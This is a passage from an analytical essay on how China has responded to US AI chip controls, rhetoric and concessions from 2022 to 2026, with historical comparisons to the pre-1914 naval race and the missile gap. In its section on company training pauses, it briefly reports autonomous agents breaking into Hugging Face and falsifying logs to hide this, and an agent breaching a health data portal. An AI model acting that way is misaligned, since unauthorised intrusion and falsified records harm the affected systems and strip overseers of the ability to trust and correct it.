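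Beijing made its first formal challenge, a mild one, on 12 December, when it requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists the case as pending. USTR replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them, according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022). Such a complaint requires little of Beijing and takes nothing away from the other side. The choice might reflect caution, as the deterrence model predicts, or a shortage of good ways to retaliate.

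In October 2023 Washington updated its semiconductor export rules and added more Chinese companies to the Entity List. Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023) reports that the Commerce Ministry strongly deplored the move. The ministry also promised "necessary measures", a phrase it later repeated.

### Minerals and the chip fund

On 3 July 2023, nine months after the first chip controls, China announced that exporters of certain gallium and germanium products would need a licence from August. According to Global Times (2023), the authorities listed eight gallium items and six germanium items and gave national security as their reason. Washington had given the same reason when it dismissed China's complaint at the WTO.

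The official notice did not present the export licences as retaliation. The American law firm Winston & Strawn judged in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that the notice appeared "calculated to respond" to controls by the United States and its allies. That is probably right. But China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to an American government estimate in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and a government with that much control over a market might want a licensing system whatever its rivals did. The new licences also applied to exports in general and did not stop them.

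Beijing responded more harshly in December 2024. On 2 December Washington widened its chip controls again, and the next day China's Ministry of Commerce (2024) banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials "in principle" and tightened checks on graphite. It also banned sales of any dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Fortune (2024) described the move as lashing back at the chip limits, but the ministry again cited national security and its international non-proliferation obligations.

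Of all the responses, China's ban on exporting certain semiconductor materials to the United States best fits the spiral model. Earlier rules had required licences for exports to any country, while this one banned exports to a single country. The choice of materials also matched the dispute over semiconductors. But ministries rarely draft such a notice overnight, so officials had probably prepared it in advance. They may have hoped that a sharp reply would discourage the next American restriction, in which case Beijing was also acting on the belief that firmness works.

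The rare-earth controls of 2025 are much harder to connect with AI. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the April controls on seven elements as part of the escalation that followed Trump's announcement of worldwide tariffs. Washington also banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that month, so the timing alone could suggest that China was responding to the chip ban. In October the U.S. Commerce Department put more Chinese companies on the Entity List, and China widened its rare-earth controls. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities* contains the usual complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American rules that bind companies abroad. Both governments were then preparing for a meeting between Trump and Xi, and new controls could also give each side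 something to trade away.

After the two leaders agreed on a truce in South Korea, China suspended its December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States from 9 November 2025, but kept the ban on sales to the American military. According to the Straits Times, China's mineral controls had helped to pressure Washington into backing down. If so, Chinese officials had reason to conclude that because the Americans had given way under pressure, they might do so again. This is the lesson the deterrence model warns about, with the roles reversed.

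If China's chip fund was a response to American pressure, it was the most expensive one. Its first round came before the American export controls, so historians could attribute to the controls only what Beijing added to its earlier plans, and nobody outside the government knows what those plans were.

### Two claims without a new restriction

The chip controls restricted China's access to chips regardless of what Americans said about them, so Beijing's response to them cannot show how it reacts to words alone. The Commission's proposal of November 2024 is a cleaner case because it restricted nothing but was one of the plainest official statements that AGI was worth a wartime effort.

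If the proposal had frightened Beijing as the spiral model predicts, the natural reply would have been a Chinese project on the same scale, with computing power gathered under state control. Well over a year later, Transformer found no concerted move of that kind. Chinese leaders may have discounted the proposal because the Commission only advises Congress, or they may have started a project in secret. China's mineral ban came within weeks of the proposal, but the chip controls imposed the day before the ban explain it better, because they account for both its date and its contents.

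The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further because it was government policy. Its first line put the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A few days later, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The titles are similar, but the conference takes place every year and a government needs months to agree on such a document, so Chinese officials could at most have adjusted how they presented theirs in response. A plan for international cooperation was also an easy way for China to look better than a rival that had just promised to dominate.

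The better evidence is the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that the American plan's opening line had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. The remark is valuable because it concerns words alone. But it is second-hand, from one unnamed person, and Sacks does not say who was winning the argument before July or whether any safety rule failed because of the line. People who want more safety rules also have a reason to tell American visitors that American rhetoric is hurting them, though the claim may still be true.

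Advocates of cooperation have met similar trouble in the United States. Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks talk of a race crowds out more useful policy. If she is right, the claim that AGI is decisive can do harm before either government changes its plans, by making it harder for people who might propose limits to be heard.

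Washington announced its race for dominance in the American plan. The AI Plus guidelines, issued a month later, left out AGI, but the Five-Year Plan included it eight months after Washington's announcement. This timing fits the spiral model, in which Beijing would be reacting to American pressure. However, one clause in a long plan is a weak response to a bid for dominance. AI systems also improved a great deal in those eight months, so Chinese planners could have added the clause in response to that progress.

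### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In 2026 Washington closed what it called loopholes in its chip rules, and China's Commerce Ministry responded in June by complaining that American abuse of export controls was disrupting supply chains. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "all necessary measures" and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the new AI talks between the two governments.

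The largest new restriction came on 16 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) called it a rule on remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology", using Trump's new name for AI. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. Under the new rule, such a data centre needs American permission once it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply even to chips already installed, if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

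The rule could do a lot to deny China advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's supply by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), which gives these figures, says the effect will depend on enforcement. Chinese companies may still rent computing power inside the United States, and they keep an exemption for systems that recommend content to users.

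Beijing first responded to the US rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors on 17 November, when the Commerce Ministry said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation but that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later.

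China's suspension of its mineral ban was due to end on 27 November, and the ban would then have resumed automatically, so Beijing could have retaliated by doing nothing. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November the ministry instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. This is poor evidence for a simple spiral, because Beijing had promised to respond to one of the most serious chip restrictions so far and passed up the easiest way to do so.

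A defender of the deterrence model can count this as a cautious response to American firmness, but there are good reasons to doubt that firmness caused it. The trade truce, with its tariff relief, runs to 10 January, so China had its own economic reasons to avoid a dispute for a few more weeks. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the ministry had extended a suspension and had not abolished any controls. The extension lasts only two months, so Beijing can threaten to let it lapse when the truce comes up for renewal. Trump had also just helped the head of Nvidia, a leading opponent of chip controls, get his job back, which Beijing may have taken as a sign that Washington would soften anyway. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, called the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global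 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Beijing's restraint over minerals did not extend to chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, quoted in The Business Times, thinks Beijing's priority is to free itself from American technology within two to three years. "The timeline has accelerated but hasn't changed," he said. He seems to mean that Beijing is pursuing the same goal faster. The day after the rule appeared, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by up to 6.5 and 6.8 per cent respectively, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short run and help Chinese chipmaking, which is also Graylin's view of the earlier controls. One day's share prices reflect investors' guesses and cannot show what Beijing will spend.

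### What the timing can show

Most of these inferences rest on one event following another, and some intervals mean much more than others. Suppose that Washington restricted Chinese technology once every 60 days on average, at random dates. If China then took some unrelated step on a day of its own choosing, the chance that an American restriction had fallen within the previous t days would be

1 − e^(−t ÷ 60)

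An unrelated Chinese step would have a 39 per cent chance of coming within a month of an American restriction, a 99 per cent chance of coming within nine months, and a less than 2 per cent chance of coming within a day. The nine months between the first chip controls and the gallium licences are therefore no evidence of a link, and the case for one has to rest on what Beijing restricted. Even a one-day gap could be a coincidence, since among ten unrelated Chinese steps there would be about a 15 per cent chance that at least one came within a day of an American restriction. The mineral ban of December 2024 is convincing as a response because both its contents and its date match.

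China wanted its own chips before the October 2022 controls, so the controls cannot have created that wish, though they could have made it more urgent, as Wong and Graylin think. American restrictions on Chinese companies also began before 2022, so the years just before the controls do not show what Beijing would have wanted without such restrictions. According to Global Times' report on the first controls, one Chinese company had been on the Entity List since 2019 and had reorganised itself to cope. The first round of the chip fund predates that listing, which makes it the best evidence that Beijing would have wanted independence in any case.

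It is hard to separate Beijing's response to American claims from its response to American measures. Sullivan spoke of the largest possible lead three weeks before the chip controls, and BIS officials then quoted him to explain them. In 2026 BIS put "Super Intelligence" in the headline of its press release about the remote-access rule. If Beijing hardens after such a move, it may be reacting to the loss of chips, to the ambition behind the move, or to both. Most of the costly Chinese responses since 2022 concern minerals, chips and trade, and China might have made them even if it had never heard of AGI.

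Isolating the effect of the claim would require a case in which Americans said that AGI was decisive and imposed no restrictions, after which Chinese policy soon changed in a way that new technology could not explain. The Commission's proposal and the first line of the Action Plan come closest to meeting the first two conditions. The only evidence for the third is one participant's complaint at a meeting in Shanghai.

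## How Beijing has responded to American restraint and offers to slow down

The deterrence model is mainly about the effects of concessions, so Beijing's reactions to chip controls test only half of it. If the model describes China well, Beijing should accept whatever Washington gives up, offer nothing in return and then ask for more. If the spiral model describes China well, Beijing should become less suspicious and make some concession of its own. Specialists who think domestic aims drive Chinese AI policy would expect American concessions to change it little.

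A case can test these predictions only if the United States gave up something it could have kept, and Beijing could see this and respond. The concession also has to come more or less alone, because if it comes with a new restriction or a promise to keep China behind, nobody can tell which one Beijing is responding to. None of the cases since 2024 meets all these conditions.

| Case | Who held back or made the offer | Was it tied to an American lead? | Beijing's response |
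|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments | No, but new chip controls followed within weeks | Made the same commitment |
| Permission to sell H200 chips | US government | Yes, better chips stayed off limits | Let companies buy few |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Two American companies | Not directly | No clear response |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | The head of one company | Yes | Objected |
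| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Trump would not put the lead at risk | Agreed |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both governments | No, Bessent kept it apart from the race | Agreed in more general words |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Volny, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the later talks). This is the clearest case of matched restraint because both states made the same promise at the same time.

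The agreement to keep AI away from launch orders also required very little sacrifice from either side. A government that distrusts AI has every reason to do this, whatever its rival does. In the payoff game, restraint was probably each side's best choice already, so the agreement required hardly any trust. Holding back from AGI while a rival may be going ahead is much harder to promise. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping the launch agreement, since launch procedures are among a state's best-kept secrets, and an outsider cannot see whether an officer who gives an order is only repeating what software told him.

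The agreement did not soften policy on anything else. Within weeks, Washington widened its chip controls and China banned exports of several minerals. A defender of the spiral model could say that one small promise could not offset so much pressure. The episode does not support the deterrence model either, because China imposed its ban in response to the new controls, which does not look like an attempt to win further concessions.

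### The H200 chips

Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China is a better test because it was a real concession. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences. By the MIT handout's reasoning, chips are also one of the riskier things to concede because they add to a rival's power. If the deterrence model were right, Beijing should have let its companies buy as many H200s as they could and then pressed for a more advanced chip.

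Beijing made companies ask for approval before buying American chips. In July 2026 an American official testified that exports had been "minimal", and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he had seen "a paucity of orders". He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind.

If he is right on both points, Beijing is sacrificing a lot for independence, with good reason. Washington tightened its chip rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it banned sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, so a Chinese official would be unwise to build a national industry on a licence that this administration or the next could withdraw. A concession that the other side can easily take back does little to reassure a frightened state. It also gives a greedy state little to exploit unless that state stocks up quickly, which Beijing did not do.

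But low orders do not prove that China had little demand for American computing power. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes Chinese companies eagerly renting advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. A company that can rent the best chips abroad may not want a weaker one at home, especially if it needs Beijing's permission to buy it. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access closed off much of this supply. If H200 orders now rise sharply, renting probably explains the earlier weak demand better than Beijing's wish for independence does, and if they stay low, the reverse is probably true.

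Neither model easily explains why Beijing turned down the H200. On the deterrence model, Beijing may have been holding out for a better offer, but that would have meant going without useful chips for months on the chance that Washington would make one. The spiral model would lead us to expect a concession in return for American restraint, and Beijing made no obvious one. It may not have seen the licences as restraint, however, because Washington kept the best chips off limits and went on adding other controls.

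The episode is therefore better evidence about the risk of this particular concession than about the psychology of concessions in general. The concession added little to Chinese power only because Beijing chose not to use it, and Washington could not have relied on that choice then and cannot rely on it next time.

### When American companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face that summer during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

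The restraint in these pauses was real, but it came from companies, not the American government. Beijing could reasonably see the pauses as repairs by firms whose products had gone wrong, and it had no American promise to match. If Chinese laboratories kept working, that would not show that anyone in China took the pauses for weakness.

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that a laboratory that slows down while its competitors continue may lose its edge. One that reports its failures makes everyone safer but bears the burden alone, and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. Zhang and Du think governments face the same problem. Washington fears that China would catch up during an American slowdown, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. On this account, a Chinese company might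 keep going after an American pause even if its managers admired the Americans for pausing.

They conclude that cooperation should be narrow. The United States can want both countries to contain AI-driven cyber incidents, which can spread through shared software and supply chains, without trusting China or slowing its own laboratories. Narrow cooperation would avoid most of the dangers in both models but would not address the race.

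### Did Chinese developers gain on the Americans?

If Chinese developers used the pauses to catch up, the gap between the best Chinese and American models should have narrowed. But the available estimates of the gap, Graylin's two to three months and ChinaTalk's six to seven, are too rough to show this. A complete two-week stop at every leading American laboratory could have narrowed the gap by two weeks at most, while the two estimates differ by about four months. The real pauses covered only some of the work at two companies, so their effect would have been smaller.

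Measuring the gap in months adds another difficulty. An analyst can measure it by how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. This gap grows by a day each day until a Chinese company releases something better, then drops suddenly. If American progress were steady and Chinese companies improved on their best model every two months, the measured gap would swing by two months between releases, even if neither country was gaining on the other. An analyst would therefore think China was falling behind if they looked just before a Chinese release, or catching up if they looked the day after.

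The effects of a pause also come late, because companies test a model after they train it. A pause in August may delay a release in the winter. ChinaTalk expects some kinds of American delay to barely change the gap, because Chinese laboratories learn from American releases. Since November, the remote-access rule has restricted the computing power that many Chinese companies rented. If their models fall behind in early 2027, the rule could have offset a gain they made in the summer.

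Stefan Bauschard, the critic of Amodei's essay, raises a more basic objection to measuring the lead in months. He points out that a lead on a benchmark may not translate into reliable real-world performance and may vanish with the next release. Under the deterrence model, Chinese developers would have exploited the pauses only if they had gained something that mattered and lasted. Nobody has shown that they did, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

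### Amodei's essay and the reply from Beijing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He addressed it mainly to other American companies and to Washington, but he also told Beijing that any slowdown would last no longer than the American lead and come with tighter chip controls. China's Foreign Ministry responded by objecting to "narratives of threat".

The ministry objected to how Amodei described China, as a frightened government understandably would, but a greedy government would object just as strongly to losing its chips. Because Amodei asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls, we can't infer from the reply how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown offered without new controls. He also could not offer one on behalf of his government, and Trump rejected the idea of slowing down two days later.

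Bauschard suggests that if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, its lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI. If he is right, China could find a slow American advance with a large lead more alarming than a fast one with a small lead, because its concern is how far behind it will end up.

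Beijing negotiated despite its annoyance. On 24 September, twelve days after the essay appeared, China's Commerce Ministry said that the Chinese and American governments had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing seems to have treated a company's proposal as separate from its own talks with the American government.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

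The first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The US–China AI dialogue opens"), published by UDN. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents.

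*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen "by November", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November". Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits, but neither promised a slowdown.

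This was matched cooperation without much restraint, and it came as part of a trade bargain. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists the AI talks among eight points of agreement, alongside a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement and the extension of earlier trade understandings. Xi may have agreed to the dialogue because he worried about AI, or because it was an easy way to please a president who could lower tariffs. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

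The incident channel could still become a useful small step of the kind Charles Osgood had in mind. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan expects them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that touches nuclear command systems.

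The distinction between accidents and attacks matters most in a crisis, when officials in Beijing might have an hour to decide whether an American AI agent inside a Chinese power company had escaped or been sent. A warning from Washington would help only if they believed it. To use the channel, each government must also admit failures that its rival could exploit, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. Its first serious use would be a fairly good test of the two models. If Washington reported an embarrassing accident, Beijing could report one of its own, or it could publicise the American one and demand new limits on American companies.

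Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, doubts that the relationship can support much more than this. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep the United States ahead. But he thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence.

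### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions.

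Volny points out that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. Bessent did not say which operations count as major, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. If Beijing matched an American commitment, it was the general one, which a government could interpret almost however it liked.

Xi's repeated warnings about control may still be evidence of how he sees the game. A shared fear of losing control lowers the trust threshold, but only if both governments have it. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA. If Xi is sincere and has heard this, he has reason to expect that the United States will not hold back, and therefore reason to keep going himself. If he is not sincere, he risks little by giving the warnings, and they suit a country that is behind.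 His government is also spreading AI through the economy under AI Plus, so he does not fear AI in general.

American officials kept the safety talks separate from the race. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the same interview (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". On 30 September, five days after the White House announced the AI dialogue, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A Chinese planner who took all this seriously would conclude that the United States wanted rules for using AI and still meant to win the race.

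Bessent also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He may have meant only deliberate attacks, but the best-known AI attack of the year came from agents built with OpenAI models. His remark shows how easily an official can see the danger in a rival's AI and overlook it in his own country's, as the psychological explanation of spirals predicts. This habit also gives Washington a reason to race that Beijing could not remove by behaving well, since Americans could cite any capable Chinese model as a threat.

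### Whose concession was it?

Neither model easily explains Beijing's mildness in Shenzhen, because both treat a state as a single actor. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Chinese officials blame divisions in the American administration for the latest export controls. She thinks this gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump and to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of his team. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," she said.

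If she is right, Beijing may see a friendly gesture from Trump as evidence about Trump and a new chip rule as evidence about the officials who drafted it. It does not draw one lesson about American resolve from every concession. The deterrence model would then have to predict a narrower form of exploitation. Beijing might conclude that a personal appeal to the president works and bring its next demand to him, but it would not conclude that the United States was weak. This exploitation could end when he leaves office.

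Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi that year, but said it would not change the American decision to compete. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was an easier subject than AI or chips, and the two sides might start there to build trust. This resembles Osgood's advice to begin with small steps, though each government may learn little from a soybean deal about how the other would treat an agreement on AGI.

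### From November to December

UDN reported that the second AI dialogue was due to take place on 27 November. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri proposed a closely related subject, developers' duties before releasing a system, in the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026). The piece is not a government statement, but its publication in a leading Chinese business outlet suggests that the subject was open to discussion.

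As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place. It may have gone ahead quietly, or officials may have postponed it until Trump and Xi meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later in December. If Beijing cancelled it because of the remote-access rule, that would slightly support the spiral model. The deterrence model would gain similar support if Beijing made the talks conditional on looser chip controls, because China would be demanding a concession for something it had already promised.

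China's statement of 1 December contains hints of both. The day before, three American departments had warned companies that new Chinese laws put them at greater risk, including possible penalties for obeying American sanctions and export controls. The Commerce Ministry answered with a list of American measures. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reports the list in detail. It included the remote-access rule, which the ministry called an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets. The ministry said the American measures departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and urged Washington to stop its unilateral restrictions.

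Beijing had demanded an end to the controls long before the friendly summits, so the demand had not grown. This weakens an argument that a defender of the deterrence model could make, that Beijing had taken the summits as a concession, given nothing in return, and was now using them to press the demand. The ministry described China's own new laws as purely defensive. Washington says much the same of its chip rules, and each government now cites the other's defensive measures as a reason for its own.

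## How rivals reacted to earlier claims of decisive advantage

Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can yet read the papers behind their decisions since 2022. Historians have had much better access to the records of three older rivalries in which a state claimed a technical lead that could settle the contest, or its rival believed it had one: the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, the American fear of a "missile gap" from 1957 to 1961, and the Soviet response to President Reagan's missile defence programme after 1983.

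### HMS Dreadnought and the German fleet

Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, the Royal Navy wanted a ship powerful enough to make every enemy ship obsolete. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and could outrun any other battleship. But it also outclassed Britain's own older battleships, so a rival that built ships of the new type had much less ground to make up.

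Germany was already trying to catch up with Britain's navy. *The Making of a Naval Race*, an article in 1914-1918-online by the Duke University historian Dirk Bönker, describes how Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Tirpitz thought such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would therefore accept Germany as an equal imperial power. According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016), he calculated that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and believed that it could neither pay for 90 nor find the crews.

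Germany raised its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and to four in 1908. Britain built faster rather than give way. In the "Navy Scare" of 1909, Britons suspected that Germany was building faster than it admitted. The government ordered many more ships and raised taxes, even though this led to a constitutional crisis. Britain also kept making its ships bigger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to pay more for each ship it built in reply.

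History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, a page for schools, lists the dreadnoughts and battlecruisers that each country added every year. The running totals are:

| By the end of | Britain | Germany | British lead in ships | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 7 | 0 | 7 | – |
| 1908 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 1910 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 1912 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1914 | 38 | 24 | 14 | 1.6 |

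Between 1908 and 1914 Britain's lead over Germany nearly tripled in number of ships but shrank as a ratio, so alarmed politicians in either country could find a figure to support them. By 1912 Germany had reached Tirpitz's ratio in the newest ships, but Britain still did not accept his terms. Bönker counts 45 British ships against 26 German ones in 1914, including those under construction. He thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, and that German naval leaders refused to admit it.

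Britain and Germany repeatedly failed to agree on limits to their fleets. The best-known attempt was British war secretary Richard Haldane's visit to Berlin in February 1912. Britain wanted to save money while keeping clear superiority, much as Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. Several German chancellors also wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz had enough power to block one. Germany passed another navy bill that year, and later proposals for a "naval holiday" were only propaganda.

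Historians still disagree about what drove the race. Seligmann finds real fear on both sides. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would make a surprise attack and destroy their fleet in harbour, as it had destroyed Denmark's in the Napoleonic Wars. They called this fear the "Copenhagen complex". The British read popular novels about a surprise German invasion, and their naval planners knew that much of the poorly defended east coast was closer to German ports than to British ones. But Seligmann also points out that German leaders wrote in secret documents that they meant to challenge British sea power. Alcántara Gil, in *The Tinderbox*, blames the conflict on aggressive German foreign policy, not on British fear of a rising power.

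Some revisionist historians deny that the German fleet worried the Royal Navy much. They think France and Russia were the real concern, and that the Admiralty used public alarm about Germany to get bigger budgets. Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and stationed them all facing Germany. Bönker's dates partly reconcile the two positions, since he thinks France and Russia largely drove British naval policy until well after 1906 and Germany became a primary concern only around 1908.

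The naval race fits the spiral model in one important respect, because Tirpitz expected his threat to win concessions and Britain built more ships instead. It fits less well if Germany wanted to expand for its own sake. Even Jervis, who named the spiral model after the First World War, later wrote that the powers may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately before 1914. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war. But losing it made German leaders fear that their country would cease to be a world power, and he thinks they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914 without this fear.

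### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then claimed far more. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection the CIA published with declassified documents, quote his February 1959 announcement that the country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Greg Thielmann reports in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that when Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, he said the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power.

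The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) concluded that the first Soviet model was so unwieldy that it was never deployed beyond four launchers at one site. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and, according to Thielmann, never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

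Late in 1957 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force forecast 500. Both later reduced their forecasts, but they remained too high. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records what each agency predicted in 1960. The revised figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), a secret estimate that the department later published.

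| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later American finding | at most 4 outside the test range | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The forecasts of 1960 were frightening because so many missiles could threaten the bases of the American bomber force, without which the United States would have lost much of its ability to retaliate. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* judged that the Soviet Union could pose this threat by the beginning of 1961, on either the CIA's or the Air Force's figures. The public heard about part of the danger while the argument was going on, when Time's *Defense* reported that American intelligence credited the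 Soviet Union with some 50 ICBMs, against ten American Atlas missiles. John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, said the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s.

To show that there were no missiles in a huge and closed country, intelligence agencies needed photographs of every place where missiles might be. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Even so, in June 1961 the CIA could not confirm a launch site outside the test range, though it thought there was good evidence for at least two to four (CIA, 1961). According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that Siberia was not full of ICBMs came in late 1961.

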